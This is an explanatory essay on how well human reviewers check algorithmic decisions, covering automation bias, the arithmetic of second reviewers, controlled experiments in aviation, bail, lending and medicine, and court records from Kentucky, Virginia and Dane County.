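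An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it also raises doubts about whether the officers judged for themselves. With a yes-or-no system that was right 95 percent of the time, officers could reach the same agreement rate by correcting every error, or by correcting none and overriding enough correct recommendations to double the number of errors. A high agreement rate is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether reviewers are correcting errors unless it is 100 percent, which would mean they are correcting none.

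Researchers who study reliance on AI have reached a similar view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. It treats people who go along with an accurate system as merely compliant, even if they get good results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell one case from another. Telling caseworkers how accurate the software is might reduce the first loss, but it would not help them see which flags are wrong.

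An office can learn more if caseworkers write down their own judgment before they see the software's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses such first judgments to define over-reliance as giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and the opposite fault as keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. The final decision alone doesn't show why a caseworker confirmed a wrong fraud flag. They may have first judged the claim honest and then been misled by the software, or they may have already suspected fraud, in which case a warning about automation bias would probably not have helped.

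### A second reviewer

Offices that distrust a single reviewer often add another. The EDPS calls this the "four-eyes principle" and says it catches occasional mistakes and reduces individual bias, but gives no measurements. The EU's AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric identifications separately.

If each of two caseworkers catches 30 percent of the wrong flags and their misses are independent, both miss 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7), so together they catch 51 percent. If they miss the same cases, together they catch only 30 percent, and the second caseworker adds nothing. That would happen if the payslip that disproves a flag were missing from the file, since both caseworkers would be reading the same incomplete file.

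Most pairs will be somewhere in between, even if they never talk to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Say half of the wrong flags are fairly obvious and each caseworker catches 50 percent of them, while the other half are obscure and each catches 10 percent. Each still catches 30 percent overall. But both miss 25 percent of the obvious errors and 81 percent of the obscure ones, or 53 percent in total, so the pair catches 47 percent instead of 51. Strigini and colleagues express the difference as a covariance, a measure of how far two people, or a person and a machine, find the same cases difficult. The covariance is negative when one tends to be good at what the other finds hard. A second caseworker with a different background or different records may therefore add more than one who is merely as good as the first.

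If either caseworker can clear a flag alone, and their mistakes are independent, the pair also wrongly clears almost 4 percent of the correct flags. With 10 percent of flags wrong, errors fall only from 88 to about 85. With 2 percent wrong, they rise from 34 to about 49. If both must agree, the pair catches only 9 percent of the wrong flags but wrongly clears almost none of the correct ones. That leaves about 91 errors in the first case and about 19 in the second, slightly fewer than with no review. Requiring agreement therefore leaves fewer errors than letting either caseworker act alone when the software is accurate, but more when it is poor.

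Having a colleague may also make each person less careful. When Gaube and colleagues tested their framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that sharing responsibility would leave neither overseer fully responsible. If each caseworker relied on the other and caught only 16 percent of the errors, together they would catch 29 percent, fewer than one attentive caseworker catches alone. The EDPS suggests that two people can judge at the same time without seeing each other's answers, so that neither sways the other. This removes one source of shared error, but it does not solve the problem of the missing payslip.

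### How many errors it takes to measure a reviewer

All of these calculations need a detection rate, but few offices know theirs, so planners may have to assume one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags possible payment errors in the main US food benefit and people correct them. If reviewers successfully correct 60 percent of the real errors that the AI flags, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target by checking flags alone. If they correct all of them, 21 do. Varying how many errors the AI finds produces almost the same spread, so the unmeasured skill of the reviewers affects the forecast about as much as the quality of the AI does.

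Measuring the rate takes more cases than one might expect. The usual formula for the number of errors needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*²

where *m* is the acceptable margin and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. For a detection rate near 30 percent and a margin of ten points, this gives about 81 errors. The answer would still be vague, since it could not distinguish a caseworker who catches 25 percent from one who catches 35. A margin of five points takes about 323 errors.

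These have to be known errors, which are rare when the software is good. If 2 percent of flags are wrong, it takes about 4,000 ordinary cases to yield 81 errors. A caseworker who closes 400 flags a week would need ten weeks to review that many, and somebody would then have to reinvestigate all 4,000 more thoroughly to find out which flags were wrong. The office would have to repeat this for every caseworker whose rate it wanted to know.

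Planted test cases avoid most of that work. The office prepares files it knows are wrongly flagged, mixes them with real ones, and counts how many the caseworker clears, much as airport security projects fictional threats onto X-ray images of luggage. If it plants one in every fifty files, collecting 81 results still takes ten weeks, but nobody has to reinvestigate thousands of claims. Planting one in ten shortens that to two weeks.

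A faster test may measure something different, however. Strigini and colleagues point out that trials of mammography software use a far higher proportion of cancers than the real figure of under 1 percent, because the trials would otherwise take too long. They add that this may change how readers perform. Caseworkers who see a wrong flag every day will probably check more carefully than those who see one every fortnight. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An office can easily forge a mismatched name, but it cannot plant a type of mistake that it has never noticed. The test also needs some flags known to be correct, because a caseworker who cleared every flag would pass a test that contained only wrong ones.

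*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of the reviewers themselves. A checklist covers items such as whether the reviewer has had training or whether there is a stop button. It requires few resources, but only a test can show whether reviewers catch errors. Tests require people who know how to run experiments, and it is unclear how often an office should repeat them, since a software update or a change of staff could make the last result obsolete. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and a test where the checklist leaves doubt. If the software is accurate, the arithmetic of checking gives a reason to test even when the checklist leaves no doubt, because a reviewer who satisfies every item may still be adding errors.

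### What the reviewer is able to change

Detecting an error is useful only if the reviewer can do something about it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements by how a person's input can affect the result. They adapt the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs, and stopping the program does not count as an output.

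In *trivial monitoring*, the program sends the person no real queries, so the person can only let the process finish or stop it. In *endpoint action*, it sends exactly one query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the result. In *involved interaction*, it sends several, with no limit fixed in advance, and its next step depends on the person's answers so far.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. A driver who receives one route and can only accept or reject it is a trivial monitor. A driver who chooses between the fastest route and the most economical one takes an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling" and answers questions about dates and luggage, and the planner may suggest taking the train.

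A fixed list of questions formally counts as little more than an endpoint action, because the program could instead offer every combination of answers in one long menu. For twenty yes-or-no questions, that menu would have over a million options. People can answer twenty questions but could never use such a menu, so a system's formal class does not show whether a person can work with it.

This classification differs from Baum and Laux's. On their account, a caseworker who can only approve or block suspensions has a constitutive role, because no suspension happens without the caseworker's approval. For Chiodo and colleagues, the same caseworker is a trivial monitor.

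The error formula fits endpoint action best, since the software produces an answer and the person keeps or changes it. Under trivial monitoring, the effect of blocking a result depends on what happens next. If the caseworker blocks a wrongful suspension, the payments continue and the error is gone. If the software has calculated a new claimant's benefit too low, blocking the result leaves the claimant with nothing until someone recalculates it. The formula doesn't apply to an involved interaction, because the software produces no separate answer that could be used to count detections and false overrides. An office would instead have to compare the whole arrangement with an alternative, such as the software working alone on the same claims.

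Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction for high-stakes decisions because the person can contribute their own knowledge and values, and can notice a problem before it reaches the final output. They accept that it makes it harder to work out who caused a mistake, and that tiredness and bias can build up over many exchanges. They argue from what a person could contribute, but don't measure how often people contribute the right thing. Whether more influence leads to more errors being corrected or created depends on how good the caseworker is.

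It can also be hard to tell which arrangement an office has. Chiodo and colleagues mention a system in which the reviewer answers "What is 1+1?", which the machine could work out itself, and another in which the reviewer answers a serious question but the reply isn't used. They also count a lender as a trivial monitor if the lender appears to make the final decision but considers only a credit score, as in a case about the German agency SCHUFA.

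### When errors are unequal or uncertain

The formula counts every error as equally bad, but people rarely see them that way. In the benefits office, an honest claimant loses their income when the caseworker misses an error, while a false override keeps money going to someone who is not entitled to it. With 2 percent of flags wrong, the caseworker prevents 6 wrongful stops and causes about 20 wrongful payments. Anyone who thinks a wrongful stop is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment should want to keep the caseworker, even though the total number of errors goes up. In general, each side of the comparison has to be weighted by how bad that kind of error is, and choosing those weights is a political or moral decision.

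Other errors cannot be identified with certainty when the reviewer has to act. A judge cannot know whether a defendant will return to court, and can make a sensible decision that turns out badly. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore argues against grading people's reliance on AI by whether the AI turned out to be right, and proposes grading it by whether they deferred when they could expect the AI to do better than they would. This is fairer to the reviewer, but it still requires an estimate of who does better on which kinds of case, which again takes records of results.

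Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues give fairness as an example, because it has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Two caseworkers may also read the same file and disagree about whether a couple who share a kitchen but not a bank account live together as partners. The office can measure how often its caseworkers agree, and it can give them criteria, as the EDPS recommends for tasks that call for discretion. But until someone decides what counts as living together, nobody can say which caseworker is wrong.

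## What controlled experiments show about people checking algorithms

Offices rarely know how many errors their reviewers catch, because nobody there has the right answers to compare with. Experimenters can choose cases with a known outcome, make the software fail on purpose, show its advice to one group and hide it from another, and count the mistakes.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation, where flight computers were taking over work from pilots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed that people with an imperfect automated aid make errors of both omission and commission. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment of this kind in detail.

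Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who checked them could have known the correct response.

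| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students gave about eleven more correct responses with the aid than without it where it worked, and about six fewer where it failed, so overall they did better with it. But they were almost exactly as accurate as the aid, even though they also had instruments that were always right. Nearly a quarter of them followed the aid's wrong instruction all six times.

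The students did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. General scepticism about a system therefore doesn't guarantee that people will check it, although students who guessed a higher failure rate tended to make fewer errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors.

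People could make errors of commission because they don't look at the other evidence, or because they look and believe the computer anyway. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. The scenario stated how reliable each source was. The students mostly went with the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer, so Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came mainly from not checking. Later experiments complicated this a little, because some people looked at the contradictory reading and discounted it, and others looked without taking it in.

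In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and explained poor monitoring of automation mainly by attention. People monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once, because the manual tasks compete for their attention and the automated one usually seems to need none. The review found the same pattern in experts and novices, and practice alone did not remove it. If this is right, a caseworker who misses wrong flags while answering the phone is not unusually careless, and having someone else take the calls might help more than urging the caseworker to be vigilant.

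### What people add on average

The cockpit students performed as well as their aid. To find out whether people usually do better than their aids, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. Because the studies measured different things, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

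People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So AI usually improved people's results, but adding a person often did not improve on the AI's results. The first comparison is the one an office needs when deciding whether to buy software for its caseworkers, while a legislature that wants to know whether a caseworker makes software safer needs something closer to the second.

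The average hides a sharp split. Where people alone were better than AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
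|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People did barely better than chance at judging hotel reviews and lowered accuracy by four percentage points, but they raised it by seventeen when identifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This fits the results, since checking improves accuracy only when people correct more errors than they introduce.

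Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards for effective oversight: the reviewer takes over when the system fails, the reviewer detects the system's errors, and the two perform better together than either could alone. A reviewer who meets the first standard may still not meet the third. An office may also not know in advance whether its software or its staff are better, so it cannot simply rely on the better one.

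The result has also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. A much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), makes it less likely that this was because researchers were learning to design better combinations. The update used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. By October 2026 it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

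Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could contribute to the second figure, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. A study that finds doctors or clerks do better with AI therefore often cannot show whether the combination does better than the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

Both analyses offer tentative evidence that people and AI may perform better together when each does a separate part of the task. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's answer to the whole problem and then made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task, and their results were slightly positive but not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better joint performance. In a benefits office, for example, software could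 compare the records while a caseworker telephones the claimant, so that each contributes something the other lacks. Experiments would have to compare the two arrangements directly to show that dividing the work causes the improvement.

### Bail, loans and jobs

Official decisions are more complicated than bird classification because reviewers may treat some groups worse than others, and because many of the decisions involve more than a prediction.

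Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, ran an experiment on bail with 554 people recruited online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released. About half of the participants also saw a risk score from a statistical model about as accurate as those in American courts. The researchers knew what the defendants had gone on to do, and paid participants more for more accurate estimates.

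Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score did. They also judged their own performance poorly, as the more confident ones tended to do worse. The score's influence in raising their risk estimates was 25.9 percent stronger for black defendants than for white defendants. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to depart from the score towards a higher risk when the defendant was black. The model did not use race as an input, so the participants introduced this difference themselves.

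A better prediction may not lead to a better decision either. A judge must weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against the defendant's liberty, and a lender with a public mission must weigh the risk of default against the loan's benefits. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a risk score changes that balance. They asked 2,140 lay participants about bail and government home-improvement loans, and separated how risky participants thought someone was from what they decided at a given level of perceived risk.

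The scores made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed their decisions. In the bail task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, and government aid fell by 8.3 percent. The first effect is small, but the second would matter a great deal to a public loan programme and would happen without a vote. Counting correct and incorrect overrides would not reveal either effect, because neither involves a factual mistake.

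Risk assessments can also skew professionals' decisions. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for a related fault they call *selective adherence*, in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype and ignore it when it doesn't. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a performance prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first experiment, with 605 people, found no automation bias, defined as deferring more to the algorithm than to the expert. The second, with 904, again found none, but participants followed a poor prediction more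 readily when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the scandal may have made officials more wary. It is equally possible that civil servants differ from the public, or that the second result was partly due to chance. Selective adherence is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is mixed.

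The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments with professionals (*The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany decided on job or loan applicants with advice from an AI. Some received advice from an ordinary system that discriminated, and others from one adjusted to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often. Their oversight did not prevent the first system's discrimination, and their own biases still affected the results when they used the second.

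This result weakens the hope that reviewers will notice unfairness. Part of the reason may be that someone who sees one applicant at a time has little chance of recognising a pattern. A loan officer can see that an applicant's salary figure is wrong, but would need to compare many similar cases to see that a system rejects too many women.

People may also fail to correct errors that should be easier to catch. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published by Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's scores on a maths test from short profiles. Students who could adjust the recommendation they received made the final estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did correct large errors, they tended to make smaller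 adjustments.

Green concludes from such research that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions that policies expect of them. The experiments on unfairness and risk prediction largely support him, but his conclusion is too general, since the people classifying birds corrected many errors and introduced few.

### Doctors with better and better systems

Medicine offers a fairer test of expertise because the reviewers have trained for years. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a mathematical model of the law of human oversight, cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament on knee MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer treats this as the kind of failure that the EU's AI Act anticipates.

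Despite this figure, patients would have been much better off with the AI. In the study, by Wang and colleagues (2023), each clinician read scans both with and without the AI, and accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent with it. Errors fell from about 13 in every hundred readings to fewer than 4, and automation bias, where the AI led the clinician astray, accounted for fewer than 2 of those.

Trials with language models show similarly mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians written cases that required treatment decisions. Those who could use GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but not significantly higher than GPT-4 alone.

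In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in a model's advice affect physicians' diagnoses. All 44 physicians had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. This group's diagnostic scores averaged 73.3 percent, against 84.9 percent for the group whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, but the training did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

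The systems have since improved far more than the doctors. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), from Microsoft AI, compares the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

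If one of these physicians reviewed the system's diagnoses of the hard cases, and the physician's accuracy on each case were independent of the system's, only the physician would be right in about 6 of every 100 cases and only the system in about 53. A physician who always insisted on their own diagnosis would therefore introduce almost nine errors for each one they corrected.

No sensible physician would do that, and checking a diagnosis is easier than finding one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that the patient's blood test rules it out. The Microsoft figures measure how well doctors diagnose, not how well they would detect the system's mistakes. But the figures do show that reviewers of such a system can no longer assume they generally know better than it does. They need a specific advantage, such as having examined the patient or knowing that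 the laboratory mixed up two samples.

### Which remedies work

Reviewers who miss errors because they don't look might catch more if they were told to look. Skitka tested this with 144 students in the flight simulator. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another that they must. A third was told to check and also taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error. Of the six wrong instructions the aid gave, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59.

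Only the explanation of automation bias made a statistically significant difference. It cut errors of commission by about a third compared with ordinary training but did not reduce errors of omission, and the students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. They flew soon after the lesson, so the experiment could not show how long the benefit lasts. The result gives modest support to the AI Act's requirement that systems enable reviewers to remain aware of this bias. It is also consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot fully prevent automation bias.

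Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a second student as co-pilot, told to help monitor the instruments. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through, so they were much like busy colleagues. This is discouraging evidence for offices that rely on a second signature.

The evidence that accountability makes people check algorithms more carefully is weaker than many assume. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and told some of them that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people careful, or careful people may be more likely to say they feel accountable. In either case, an employer cannot create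 that feeling just by announcing a rule.

The pilots also tended to "remember" instrument readings that they would have expected but that had not appeared. Offices that ask reviewers to justify decisions in writing face a similar risk, because a caseworker could sincerely describe a check that never took place.

Software designers favour explanations as a remedy, such as listing the factors behind a fraud flag or highlighting the suspicious part of a scan. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 analysis found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this could be because explanations persuade people to follow an AI that performs better than they do.

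Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think people need feedback to work well with AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and noted which experiments gave participants the right answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Explanations may help only after people have seen which ones accompany wrong answers.

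None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Feedback is also hard to provide in practice. A caseworker who confirms a wrong flag may never hear about it unless the claimant appeals, and a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Offices could provide some feedback by reinvestigating a sample of files or by revealing the answers to planted test cases, but for many decisions reviewers will learn the right answer late or never.

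Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first and could then revise their answer, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

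Having reviewers decide before they see the software's flag probably has the strongest case of these remedies, because it makes them look at the file, the step that attention research finds missing. But a caseworker who must first reach a conclusion about every claim saves little time, and managers bought the software largely to save time.

An office can change what the reviewer sees instead of changing the reviewer. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that were especially likely to mislead clinicians reading knee scans. They estimated from the existing readings that withholding those outputs would reduce automation bias by 41.7 percent, but did not test this on new readings. The approach is attractive because it requires no extra effort from a tired reviewer, but somebody first has to collect enough data on the software's mistakes to know which outputs to withhold.

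### What a laboratory leaves out

According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in the 2024 analysis lasted one session, with no practice and a median of 30 cases. A caseworker with 400 flags a week would handle that many in less than half a day. Over months, the caseworker might learn where the software tends to fail, or might stop opening the files. The experiments don't show which would happen, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their results do not establish effects on learning or on whether people keep their skills.

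Errors are also much more common in laboratory experiments than in real use, just as cancers are more common in mammography trials than in ordinary screening. The cockpit aid failed on 12 events in 100, and half the cases in the medical trial contained a planted error. People could therefore detect a smaller share of errors in practice than they did in these experiments.

Stakes could have the opposite effect. Decisions in the online bail studies sent nobody to jail, and participants hurried. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) found that most participants judged a case in less than ten seconds, and that they did not anchor on the algorithm's prediction. It also found that judges' real decisions depend partly on factors unrelated to the likelihood of another arrest. A judge who departs from a risk score may therefore be misjudging the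 risk or considering something else, such as the defendant's children.

Green and Chen admit that lay participants cannot stand in for experts, but they defend the method. They cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as other people, and online experiments whose results resembled what researchers later saw among judges using risk scores. They also argue that it is better to find a problem with volunteers than with defendants. That is a good reason to run such experiments before an agency adopts a system, though good results would not prove the system safe.

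An employer's influence is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. An experimenter asks for accurate answers and doesn't mind how often people override the software. A manager may have a savings target or a backlog, or may dislike having to explain overrides, like the local managers in Poland who discouraged employment advisers from changing the algorithm's categories. Participants whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed after its experiment said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even though no employer was watching, and that they wanted guidance on when they could override the AI.

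## What records from courts, child protection and medicine show

Records of decisions by judges, social workers and doctors can show how reviewers outside the laboratory use their power to override algorithms, but the records often don't show what the right decision was.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and jails the other 200. If 120 of the 800 miss court or commit a crime, the court can count those releases as mistakes. But it cannot tell how many of the 200 were jailed by mistake, because no one can observe what they would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

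This problem makes it hard to tell whether an override was right. Suppose the algorithm had recommended releasing 50 of the 200 jailed defendants. A researcher could assume that those 50 would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, but the judge may have jailed them because of something the score left out, such as a threat to a witness.

Other fields have similar gaps. A child protection agency learns little about families it never visits, and a doctor who sees nothing suspicious on a scan does not order a biopsy. Researchers can get around these gaps if access to the algorithm or cases before judges are assigned at random, or if another institution, such as a hospital, records what happened to everyone.

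### Kentucky and Virginia

Many American courts adopted risk scores hoping to lock up fewer people. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and stressed that the results depend on how judges use the scores.

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Over the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. But Megan Stevenson, the law professor who measured the rise, found that more than half of it had disappeared by the start of 2016. Judges "were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). An evaluation covering only the first few months would have missed the decline.

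*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) uses the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. After that, they also received a recommendation of lenient bail when the score was below a cut-off. Albright found that, for cases near the cut-off, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, although it gave judges no new information about the defendant's risk. It may have worked by protecting judges from blame, since they could point to an official recommendation if the defendant later committed a crime.

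The lenient recommendations benefited white defendants more than black defendants, widening the racial gap in lenient bail among people with identical scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two causes that Albright identified in an earlier version of the study. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, which would widen the gap across the state even if each judge treated black and white defendants alike. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black.

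In Virginia, judges see risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores, but found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In the paper's 2019 version, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

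One reason was that judges systematically showed leniency to young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. A judge who is lenient because they consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old has not misread the score, though such overrides look like errors when they are assessed only by reoffending.

Agreement with a score can be just as hard to interpret. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a 2025 article drawing on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to justify harsh pretrial decisions. These judges faced heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, among other pressures. The record may then make it look as if a judge followed the algorithm when the judge only used it as a justification. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these aids have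 so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Comparing decisions before and after a reform cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. Dane County in Wisconsin avoided this problem with a randomised trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, officials deciding on bail saw a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The score uses a defendant's age, criminal history and current charge to rate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying.

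A trial of this kind measures the effect of showing judges the score, which is separate from the quality of the score. If judges ignore the score, showing it has no effect, however good or bad it is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains how to measure this effect even though some outcomes are missing. The invented figures below illustrate the method.

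| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge does not see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 580 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 280 |

Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit a crime if released on a signature bond. Ten fewer of these people received a signature bond when the judge saw the score, so the judge must have set cash bail for ten more of them. By the same reasoning, the judge set cash bail for 20 more people who would not have committed a crime on a signature bond. Showing the score therefore corrected 10 mistakes and caused 20. This calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, but it does not require knowing what any particular person given cash bail would have done on a signature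 bond.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 24 percent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the rate of mistaken decisions.

No defendant had bail set by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for that comparison, using the best and worst assumptions about the missing outcomes. Using the score alone would still have led to unnecessary cash bail for more people than the judge's decisions did. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were preferable even if failing to set cash bail for someone who then commits a violent crime is almost three times as bad as setting it unnecessarily. The researchers did not find the score alone clearly better for any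 outcome they studied, however they weighted the two mistakes.

An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), also found little overall effect. It found some hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported much the same final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Officials responded to the score. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when officials saw the score, compared with 58 percent when they did not. But among all defendants, 28 percent committed a new crime when officials saw the score and 27 percent when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days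 in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

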